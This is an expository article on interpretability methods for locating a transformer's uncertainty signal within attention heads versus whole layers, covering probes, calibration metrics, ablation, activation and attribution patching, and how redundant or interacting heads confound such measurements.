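# Do attention heads or whole layers carry a transformer's uncertainty signal?

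## Uncertainty signals and the parts of a transformer layer

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Almost all of them are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers of the same design. Anyone who has the model's files can record the numbers inside each layer as it runs. Some of these numbers, called uncertainty signals, rise or fall with how likely the model is to be wrong or to reply that it does not know. Researchers find such signals in individual layers fairly easily, but they have had more trouble working out which part of the layer a signal comes from.

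In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) put trivia questions to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). They recorded the state of the layers at the end of each question, before the model began to answer, then averaged the states separately for questions it went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. The two averages differed. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, they scored new questions by where their states fell along the line between the averages. Given one question that the model went on to answer correctly and one that it got wrong, the first scored higher about 80 per cent of the time. The confidence percentages that the same model gave when asked ranked the correctly answered question higher 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

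Separation by uncertainty was poor in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the stack, so something in the layers up to that point must be adding the information. Each layer has many parts that work in parallel, and the layer-by-layer results don't show which of them add it.

### Inside a layer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers taken from a learned table. In the 28-layer model that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines, the list has 2,048 entries. The vector keeps this length through every layer, and every part of each layer adds to it. This running vector, one for each token position, is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as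 a communication channel that does no processing of its own, and say that the parts of the model pass information to each other only by adding to it and taking input from it.

A layer makes two additions. First come the attention heads, all at once, and then the MLP block (many papers call it the feedforward network). In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ changes like this:

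$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}_h(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are much shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The head then compares the current token's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token up to that point. The better the match, the larger the attention weight:

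$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}(x)_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the head mixes 88 per cent of the first token's value $v_1$ with 12 per cent of the second's. The output projection $W_O$ maps the mixture back to the full length of the residual stream. Queries and keys determine where a head takes its information from, while values and the output projection determine what it copies. An experiment that records only attention weights therefore shows where the information comes from but not what the head copies.

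The heads of a layer do not depend on each other's results. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, say this makes head-by-head experiments possible, because a researcher can ablate one head (replace its output inside the running model) while the rest of the layer runs as usual.

In the standard design, the MLP block operates on each token position independently (*Assign and Add*, 2026). It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. So it can compute new values from what is already at a position but, unlike attention, can't bring in information from other positions.

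Researchers usually look for an uncertainty signal at the last token of the prompt, which is often the same formatting token whatever the question was. Before the first layer, nothing at that position should then predict anything about the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used this to check their method and discarded a setting that failed. Because only attention heads move information between tokens, a head must have brought any information about the question that appears there in later layers. But the head may have brought only the name of an obscure wrestler, for example, and an MLP block may have turned that name into something like "unfamiliar". In that case, either the head or the MLP block could reasonably be said to carry the signal.

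A normalisation step before each block rescales the vector to a standard size, so one head's effect on later parts depends somewhat on how much all the others have added. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the model picks its next token from them.

### What counts as uncertainty

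Papers on the subject measure at least five different things, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the next.

The spread of the next-token distribution comes straight from the model's output. Its usual measure is the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. If one token has probability 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) sets this formula beside a plainer measure, the probability of the chosen token, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) adds the margin between the two leading candidates. These sound interchangeable, and they aren't. Take one distribution with two tokens at 0.5 each, and another with one token at 0.5 and fifty more at 0.01. The top probability is the same. The entropy is 1 bit in the first case and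 about 3.8 in the second, so by entropy the second is far less certain. By margin (0 against 0.49) it is far more certain.

All of these measures also vary with wording. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" has a spread-out distribution over its first token, even though both answers name the same city. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring the spread over the groups.

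Probes aim at something else, usually the probability that the answer will be correct. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal values as its input. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about the simplest kind. With $\mu_{\text{right}}$ and $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ for the two averages and $\mu$ for the midpoint between them, a new state $h$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}.$$

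A good score shows that the information is present. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes that whether the model uses that direction is a separate question, which only an intervention can settle.

Another, more mundane worry is that the probe has picked up how hard the question looks. For programming tasks, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicts success to some degree, though a probe does much better. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with each other. In 9 of their 11 fact-recall settings, a classifier built on weighted word counts of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran the best test of this. A classifier given only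 the question's text beat their probe on trivia in five of the six models, but when they applied both to questions about cities or birth years without retraining, the probe did better in all six. Their probe therefore seems to pick up something about the model and not just the question, at least for facts, though it was close to useless on school mathematics.

Stated confidence is what the model reports when asked, in words or as a number. It depends heavily on how the question is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models (an open family, tested at 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) to express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. The three measures barely correlated. The highest correlation between any two was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly nine in ten of the numbers were 90 or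 higher, but in over a quarter of those cases the same model chose to pass. Studies that compare stated confidence with token probabilities disagree about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can depend on the way of measuring, even for identical answers.

Some experiments choose a word in advance, such as "unknown" or "True", and record the probability the model gives it. That probability comes from the same distribution as the entropy, but the two can give opposite indications of uncertainty. For example, a model that puts 0.95 on "unknown" has very low entropy, which would normally indicate confidence, yet it is about to decline to answer.

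Finally, a researcher can disturb the model's internal values as it runs, for example by switching off a few random heads, and see how easily the answer changes. This method doesn't require probabilities, because an answer counts as certain if it stays the same under most disturbances.

### A wrong answer at 98 per cent

These measures disagree often enough to matter. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them again inside a slightly different prompt, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project. When asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had correctly answered "hydrogen chloride". With the child's message in front, it answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy of practically zero. Two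 of the measures above therefore indicated near-total certainty in a wrong answer.

In the Mistral models tested, between 10 and 40 per cent of such errors lay above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (Van Dijk, 2026) gives the likely reason, which is that training rewards fluent continuations, and a fluent falsehood can be very probable.

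A follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), *HACK*, offers some evidence that the model "knew" the answer in a deeper sense. It sorts wrong answers into four kinds, by knowledge and by certainty. Pushing the model's internal values in a helpful direction removed up to 22 per cent of the errors where the model had earlier shown the right answer, and less than 8 per cent where it never had. So knowledge and certainty are separate inside the model, and a head that tracks one may be unrelated to the other.

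### Three ways to keep score

Suppose a signal gives five answers the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and that the answers with 0.6 and 0.2 are wrong.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six such pairs here and lower in one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would not change it.

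Expected calibration error instead measures how closely scores match accuracy, so that answers scored 0.7 should be correct 70 per cent of the time. The calculation sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin has an average score of 0.73 and 67 per cent correct, and the lower has 0.30 and 50 per cent. The error is 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.12. With ten bins, each answer has its own bin and the same data give an error of 0.36, so the error is hard to interpret without knowing which bins were used.

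The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and its outcome, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. Here it is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.17.

Now replace the signal with one that gives every answer 0.6, which is exactly the share of correct answers. Its calibration error is a perfect 0. It also tells nobody anything: the AUROC falls to 0.5 and the Brier score worsens to 0.24. The Brier score catches this because it has a part for calibration and a part for "resolution", which measures how far the signal sorts the answers into groups with different success rates. Ghosh and colleagues found much the same pattern in real data, on 842 questions for which they had all three signals:

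| Signal | Calibration error (15 bins) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (five labels) | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence looks best in the first column because, after adjustment, it stays close to the average success rate. The choice of metric matters just as much when testing a single head. If switching off the head lowers every confidence score by 0.1, calibration error and Brier score will generally change, but AUROC won't. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the head matters for uncertainty, even with results from the same run.

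### What hangs on the location

If a handful of heads produced the signal, a monitor could record a few hundred numbers per token and ignore the rest of the layer. If the signal is spread over the layer, the monitor needs a probe on the whole residual stream. Monitoring only the heads would save little, however. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their whole-layer probe in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and it reached most of its performance with 160 example questions. Applying the probe takes almost no compute compared with generating an answer.

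Knowing the signal's location would help more with editing a model. If a few heads carried the signal, an engineer who wanted the model to admit ignorance more often could strengthen or weaken those heads and leave the others alone. Kadem and Zheng describe work that has already suppressed toxic outputs in this way. If the signal were spread over the layer, the engineer would have to shift the residual stream itself, which every later head and MLP block takes as its input, and the side effects would be harder to foresee.

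## How a layer's signal is divided among its attention heads

Whether a few heads or a whole layer carry a signal is partly a matter of arithmetic, because a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs. The usual way of writing down a transformer hides this. It joins the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that vector by one large matrix, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues split the matrix into blocks, one per head, and show that the result stays the same:

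$$[r_1, r_2, \dots, r_H]\,W_O = r_1 W_O^{(1)} + r_2 W_O^{(2)} + \dots + r_H W_O^{(H)}$$

Here $r_h$ is the mixture of values that head $h$ has collected from the tokens so far. Each term on the right is the full-length vector that one head adds to the residual stream.

Now suppose a researcher has found an uncertainty signal in the form of a direction $u$ of length one, such as the line between the average states for right and wrong answers. The position of a state along that line is its dot product with $u$, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products:

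$$u \cdot x^{\text{mid}} = u \cdot x + \sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h, \qquad c_h = u \cdot \text{head}_h(x)$$

The number $c_h$ is the head's direct contribution. A head that contributes the same amount on every question doesn't help distinguish sure from unsure, so the relevant quantity is the difference between its average contribution on questions the model gets right and its average on questions it gets wrong. These differences add up in the same way as the contributions themselves.

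Take a layer with four heads, whose contributions to the gap between right and wrong answers are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Together they add 2.0. Their shares $p_h$ of the total are 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, and the effective number of heads is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_h p_h^2} = \frac{1}{0.2025 + 0.0625 + 0.04 + 0.01} = \frac{1}{0.315} \approx 3.2.$$

The signal is about as concentrated as it would be if 3.2 heads carried it equally. This number would be 1 if one head carried the whole signal and 4 if four heads shared it equally.

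A layer can have a low effective number of heads even when many small contributions make up much of its signal. If one head in a layer of 32 contributes half of the gap and the other 31 split the rest evenly, the effective number is 3.9, but keeping only the four largest heads would preserve just 55 per cent of the signal. Negative contributions are a bigger problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes heads that consistently make a model worse at its task. If two heads contribute 3 and −1, their shares are 1.5 and −0.5, and the formula gives a meaningless 0.4 heads. Using absolute values gives 1.6, but the shares are then no longer fractions of the actual gap.

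### Where the sum stops being exact

The sum covers only what one layer's heads add. The term $u \cdot x$ contains everything earlier layers added along the same direction. If the total gap at this point is 8, the four heads above account for a quarter of it, and tracing the other three quarters requires repeating the calculation for earlier layers.

Normalisation also stops the heads' shares from adding up, in a less obvious way. Suppose the stream has a component of 3 along $u$ and 4 along a perpendicular direction, so its length is 5. After rescaling to length one, its component along $u$ is 0.6. Removing a head that added all of the 4 raises that component to 1.0, even though the head's direct contribution along $u$ was zero. Researchers can make the shares add up again by fixing the scale at its value in the ordinary run, but the shares then no longer describe what would happen if the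 head were missing.

The MLP block that follows is non-linear, so its output for two heads together is generally not the sum of its outputs for each separately, and there may be no fair way to divide the result between them. Heads in later layers then compute new queries and keys from the altered stream, and they can amplify what an earlier head added, copy it to another position, or delete it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do a kind of memory management by reading what an earlier layer added to the stream and adding its negative. A head's direct contribution in layer 12 may therefore be gone by layer 20.

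### What one ordinary run shows

Direct contribution is one of four measurements researchers take from each head without interfering with the model. The easiest to record is the head's attention weights, such as how much weight goes from the last token to the subject of the question, or how widely the weight is spread. The weights always add up to one, even when no token is a good match. If the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, even if its attention pattern is striking.

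Kadem and Zheng review several experiments that give evidence against using these weights to measure importance. In one, very different attention patterns led to identical predictions. In another, removing the tokens with the most attention often made little difference, while removing tokens with very little attention sometimes ruined the result. When researchers ablated heads, those with large average weights were no more important than others. Attention weights can still predict uncertainty, because a pattern can reliably accompany wrong answers without helping to cause them.

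The length of a head's output vector is a better guide to how much the head does, though not to what it does. A head whose output has length 10 but lies at a right angle to $u$ contributes nothing directly to the signal, while a head whose output has length 1 and points along $u$ contributes 1. The dot product with $u$ accounts for both length and direction. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a version of it for the end of the model, where the difference between two candidate tokens' logits (their scores before softmax) also corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. Each component then contributes separately to that difference, again setting normalisation aside.

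The last measurement uses a separate classifier, or probe, trained on each head's output instead of starting from the layer's direction $u$. The researcher then compares how well the probes predict correctness. This can find information that a head adds along some other direction, which $c_h$ would miss. But a probe will also do fairly well on a head that copies a footballer's name to the last token, even if the head copies every name in the same way, because the model tends to know more about famous footballers than obscure ones. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) add in *Causal Head Gating* that a simple probe can overlook information and a complex one can fit accidental patterns. The heads' scores also can't be added together, because two heads with an AUROC of 0.75 each might hold the same information or quite different information. Distinguishing these cases requires a probe trained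 on both heads together.

### Ablation, with zero, an average or another input

Ablation changes the run itself. In the sum for the layer, the researcher takes out one head's output and puts a replacement $r$ in its place:

$$x^{\text{mid}} \;\rightarrow\; x^{\text{mid}} - \text{head}_h(x) + r$$

The rest of the model then runs as usual, and the researcher measures what has changed at the output or at some later layer.

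The choice of $r$ affects whether ablation removes only the difference between right and wrong answers or also the constant part of the head's contribution. Suppose the head that contributed 0.9 to the gap has a direct contribution averaging 5.9 on questions the model gets right and 5.0 on questions it gets wrong. Zero ablation ($r = 0$) removes the difference of 0.9, but it also shifts states by 5 or more on average along $u$. Later layers were trained with that constant amount present, so if the model then breaks down, the cause may be the loss of the constant rather than the difference. Mean ablation sets $r$ to the head's average output over many inputs, which contributes 5.45 here. This removes the difference but keeps the constant, because states for right answers move down by 0.45 on average and states for wrong answers move up by the same amount.

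Resample ablation replaces a head's output with one from a run on another input. If the model is working on a question it can answer and the replacement comes from one it can't, the state moves down by 0.9 on average. The replacement is a vector that this head really produces, whereas an average of thousands of outputs may resemble none of them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites earlier work that favors resampling because zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations that could actually occur. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer resampling to either alternative, and they consider mean ablation "slightly more principled" than zero ablation.

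Resampling also lets the researcher choose what to change. To study stated confidence, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, gave a model its own wrong answer and asked how confident it was. They then ran the same prompt with only the answer changed to the correct one. When they ablated a component, they replaced its output with the one from this second run. The effect of the ablation therefore depends on which answer was in the prompt, whereas zero ablation would have removed everything the component does.

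Nam and colleagues use a graded form of zero ablation. They multiply each head's result by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, just before the output projection:

$$[G_1 r_1,\; G_2 r_2,\; \dots,\; G_H r_H]\,W_O$$

An optimiser sets the gates of all the model's heads at the same time so that the model predicts the text of a task as well as possible. It does this twice, once with slight pressure towards keeping heads and once with slight pressure towards removing them. A head counts as facilitating the task if its gate stays open despite pressure to remove it, as interfering if its gate closes despite pressure to keep it, and as irrelevant if its gate simply follows the pressure. Because the method looks for a set of heads that works together, it avoids one weakness of testing heads one at a time.

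### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching copies a head's output from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The model first runs on a "clean" prompt, and the researcher saves what each component adds. It then runs on a "corrupted" prompt, which differs in one key detail and leads to a different answer. In the last run it gets the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's output taken from the clean run. For a metric $M$, usually the difference between two logits, the fraction of the effect recovered is

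$$F_h = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In an invented example, the clean prompt asks whether the model knows where a famous footballer was born, and the corrupted prompt asks the same about an obscure one. $M$ is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", which is 3.0 for the famous player and −1.0 for the obscure one. If copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises $M$ to 0.6, the head recovers (0.6 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.4, or 40 per cent, of the difference. A head that recovers nothing scores 0, and scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

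Copying can also go from the corrupted run into the clean one, which is the same as resample ablation with a matched pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call copying from the clean run into the corrupted one denoising. Noising shows which components the clean behaviour needs, while denoising shows which are enough to restore it. A component can meet either condition without meeting the other, although the two are easily confused.

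A late component can seem to be enough on its own because the output a researcher copies from the clean run was computed from clean versions of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer combines the two. Copying the neuron's clean output is enough to restore the answer, so the head doesn't appear in the results, but noising reveals both.

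Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. In the footballer example, a head that moves the topic "place of birth" to the last token would be essential to the answer but would score zero, because both prompts contain the same topic. Patching is just as likely to give a score to a head that doesn't carry uncertainty. Famous and obscure names also differ in spelling, length and nationality, and copying a head that carries any of these will make some difference. Good prompt pairs are harder to build for uncertainty than for facts, because it is hard to change how much information a model has about a person without switching to a different person.

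How the prompt is corrupted also affects the result. Some studies add random noise to the vectors of the key tokens instead of swapping the tokens for others. When Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL (an older OpenAI model), noise produced a peak two to five times higher than swapping did. They also tested single heads in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the right name to the end. With probability or logit difference as the metric, a sweep over single heads detected at most one of the three, so such a sweep may not find all the heads behind something as vague as uncertainty.

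Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most as a metric. Adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so a head that adds the same amount to the logit can look crucial or irrelevant when measured by probability. They also allow metrics from inside the model, such as the position along a probe's direction. In uncertainty research, $M$ can be either the probe's score or the model's words. Patching shows which heads produce the signal if $M$ is the probe's score, and which heads affect what the model reports if $M$ is the model's words, and these need not be the same heads.

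### Path patching and attribution patching

Changing one head's output changes the input of everything after it. If the probe's score falls, the head may have added the signal itself, or it may have supplied a later head that did. Path patching separates these cases by letting the change reach only one chosen receiver. The procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) goes like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the output of every attention head.
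2. Run the original prompt again with head $h$ set to its output from the altered run and all other heads held at their original outputs. Compute the MLP blocks and the normalisation afresh. Save the value that the receiver would now have.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver, to the saved value, and measure the effect on the output.

If the receiver is the residual stream after the last layer, the result is the head's direct effect on the model's next-token scores. "Direct" here excludes routes through other heads, which the procedure blocks, but includes routes through the MLP blocks, which it recomputes. In the case of the obscure wrestler, where a head brings in the name and an MLP block produces the signal from it, path patching attributes the whole effect to the head, while the dot product $c_h$ attributes none of it unless the name itself lies partly along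 $u$. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the technique into a formal language for claims about location, which is useful because "this head carries the signal" can refer to either the path-patching result or the dot product.

Cost is a problem for all of these methods. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces them with an estimate. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and then makes one backward pass, which gives the gradient, meaning how fast the metric changes with each number inside the model. If $a_h$ is the head's output, the estimated effect of patching is

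$$\hat{\Delta}_h = \left(a_h^{\text{clean}} - a_h^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_h}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Nanda estimates the saving for GPT-2 XL at a factor of about 30,000. The formula resembles the direct contribution. If $M$ is the position along $u$ in the stream right after the heads have added to it, its gradient is $u$, so $\hat{\Delta}_h$ is the difference between the head's direct contributions in the two runs, and the estimate is exact. For a metric at the end of the model, the gradient replaces $u$ and accounts for everything downstream, but only for very small changes.

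The estimate for a layer's whole attention output is also the sum of the estimates for its heads. Estimates don't add up across layers, because a head's output already depends on heads in earlier layers. According to Nanda, the approximation is decent for small pieces such as single heads and bad for large ones such as the entire residual stream. He recommends using it to find candidates, then checking them with real patching. The method also works on single connections between components. Syed, Rager and Conmy estimate the importance of every connection this way in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, and report that the result beats existing methods based on actual patching.

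Candidates that the estimate overlooks will never get to the check. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two kinds of failure that cause such misses. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measure where the error comes from. With $\delta$ for the change in the head's output, the true effect is

$$\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

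where $H$ here is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang compute the next one with an additional backward pass, and when it is about as large as the estimate, the estimate could be badly wrong in size or even have the wrong sign. Most of this error arises in the rest of the network, after the patched component. Corrections based on the component's own curvature made things worse in their tests. Applying their correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B.

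### Four ways for heads to carry a signal

All these measurements are meant to distinguish between four possibilities. One head may carry the signal alone. Several heads may each carry a different part of it, or each hold a full copy. Or the signal may appear only when certain heads act together.

Direct contributions can't tell the last three apart. Imagine two heads, A and B, that each add 1 along $u$ when a question is about something familiar and 0 when it isn't. Each has half of the gap, and the effective number of heads is 2. Now consider three MLP units that might come next:

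$$\frac{A+B}{2}, \qquad \min(1,\; A+B), \qquad \max(0,\; A+B-1)$$

All three units output 1 for a familiar question and 0 for an unfamiliar one. Setting A to 0 on a familiar question, as resample ablation would, lowers the output of the averaging unit to 0.5, leaves the unit with a ceiling at 1 and lowers the unit with a threshold to 0. The ablation therefore removes half, none and all of the signal, respectively. Copying A's output from a familiar question into an unfamiliar one gives the same three outputs, but here they mean that half, all and none of the signal is recovered.

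Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements ADDER, OR and AND gates, and Heimersheim and Nanda describe the last two in similar terms. The predictions are:

| What carries the signal | Ablating one head | Ablating all the heads involved | Copying one head's output into the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | All lost if it is the right head, otherwise nothing | All lost | All recovered if it is the right head, otherwise nothing |
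| Separate shares | That head's share lost | Sum of the shares lost | That head's share recovered |
| Redundant copies | Little or nothing lost | All lost | All or nearly all recovered |
| Interaction | All or nearly all lost | No more lost than with one | Little or nothing recovered |

A study that only ablates heads one at a time can easily misjudge how the signal is divided. If ablating any one head changes nothing, the signal may be spread thinly over many heads, several heads may carry copies of it, or it may come from somewhere else. If ablating a head destroys the signal, that head may carry all of it or may be one of several that must work together. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated head, produces much the same results as redundant copies.

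Chen and colleagues checked the pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. They searched for connections once with noising and once with denoising, then classified those found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. Next, they removed one or two connections leading to the same component and measured how far the output probabilities moved. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did very little, and for ADDER gates, removing the second did considerably more damage. The test is not fully independent, because the noising search had already selected connections by the effect of removing one, but comparing one removal with two adds new information. OR gates almost always joined heads that do the same job, which fits the idea that these heads are copies. It remains unclear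 how common each kind of gate is, because one search method found nearly equal numbers and another found mostly ADDER gates.

The gradient estimate fails on these gates where the units are flat. When A and B are both 1, lowering either head slightly doesn't change the output of the unit with the ceiling. The gradient is zero, so attribution patching in the noising direction misses both copies. When both are 0, the threshold unit is also flat, so attribution patching in the denoising direction misses the interaction. A layer could therefore contain many redundant heads even if attribution patching identifies none as important.

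Papers often call a signal "distributed" or "emergent" without saying which row of the table they mean. The words become exact with a simple comparison. Let $L(A)$ be the loss from ablating A, $L(B)$ the loss from ablating B, and $L(A,B)$ the loss from ablating both:

$$I = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

A signal is distributed if several heads have substantial shares and $I$ is close to zero, so that the losses from single heads add up to the joint loss. $I$ is positive for redundant copies (1 − 0 − 0 in the example) and negative for an interaction (1 − 1 − 1). The term "emergent" is best kept for interactions, where the signal exists only in the combination and no division into shares is correct. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, found a joint loss well below the sum of the single losses. This doesn't prove emergence, because their components lie in different layers, and $I$ is also negative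 when one component supplies the next in a chain.

A layer of 32 heads has 496 pairs and more than 4 billion possible subsets, which is too many to test. Results from Nam and colleagues suggest that single-head scores miss much of how heads work together. They fitted their gates ten times, from different random starts, to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On questions about syntax, about 70 per cent of the heads counted as facilitating in at least one fit, but no more than 1.5 per cent did so in all ten. The models evidently contain many different sets of heads that can do the task, and whether a given head matters depends on which others are active.

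Even when the shares add up, they may not be a stable property of the heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes small transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the correct computation is known in advance. That computation fixed only the heads' combined contribution, and the individual contributions did not have to match the parts of the task. The four heads in the example above could each contribute 0.5, and the layer would still pass on a gap of 2.0.

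The sum at the start of this section also limits where copies and interactions can arise. The heads of one layer run in parallel, so ablating one moves the state along $u$ only by the change in that head's direct contribution. For a linear signal measured immediately after the heads' outputs are added, before normalisation, the heads can only have separate shares. The effects in the last two rows of the table arise later, in the MLP block, in later layers or in the choice of a word. Anyone claiming that a layer's heads produce an emergent signal must therefore state where the signal was measured.

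### Removing a head from the probe or from the model

Many studies train a probe on one measurement per head, such as how widely each head's attention is spread, and then delete a head's measurement to see how much worse the probe gets. This method, feature removal, resembles ablation but leaves the model and its answers unchanged.

Feature removal tests whether the remaining measurements contain the same information. If the measurements from two heads are identical, deleting either one does not reduce the probe's accuracy. The model might still use only one of those heads, in which case only ablating that one would change its answers. The probe can also depend heavily on a head that the model does not use. For example, a head's attention may spread out whenever the model is about to be wrong, even though the head's output has no effect on later computation. Deleting that head's measurement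 would then make the probe much less accurate, but ablating the head would not change the model's answers.

A small drop in AUROC after removing one head does not show that other heads hold copies of its signal. Suppose 16 heads each carry a weak signal of correctness with independent, normally distributed noise, so that a probe on any one of them has an AUROC of 0.57. A probe on all 16 reaches 0.76, and one retrained without one of the heads still reaches 0.75. Each head looks dispensable even though none duplicates another. Training a probe on one head alone distinguishes the two cases, because a head with a perfect copy of the signal would reach 0.76 by itself instead of 0.57.

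## Why removing or swapping a head can mislead

When a researcher ablates heads one at a time, the shares of the uncertainty signal lost need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose heads A and B each contribute 1 when a model is sure of its answer and 0 when it isn't, and a later MLP block passes on the larger of the two, max(A, B). Removing either head alone loses none of the signal, because the other is a redundant copy, but removing both destroys it.

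If the block instead passes on the product A × B, each head scores 100 per cent and the two effects add up to 200 per cent. With a product of three heads, the total would be 300 per cent. Each measurement is correct, but the percentages aren't shares of a whole.

Removing a head can also mislead when two heads are imperfect copies of each other. If the signal is the larger of their contributions, and A contributes 1.0 and B contributes 0.9, removing A lowers the signal by 0.1 and removing B doesn't change it. B looks irrelevant, although it could supply 90% of the signal alone.

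In the task with John and Mary, GPT-2 small normally gives the right name a logit 2.57 higher than the wrong name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three heads that copy the right name to the end, and this margin changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

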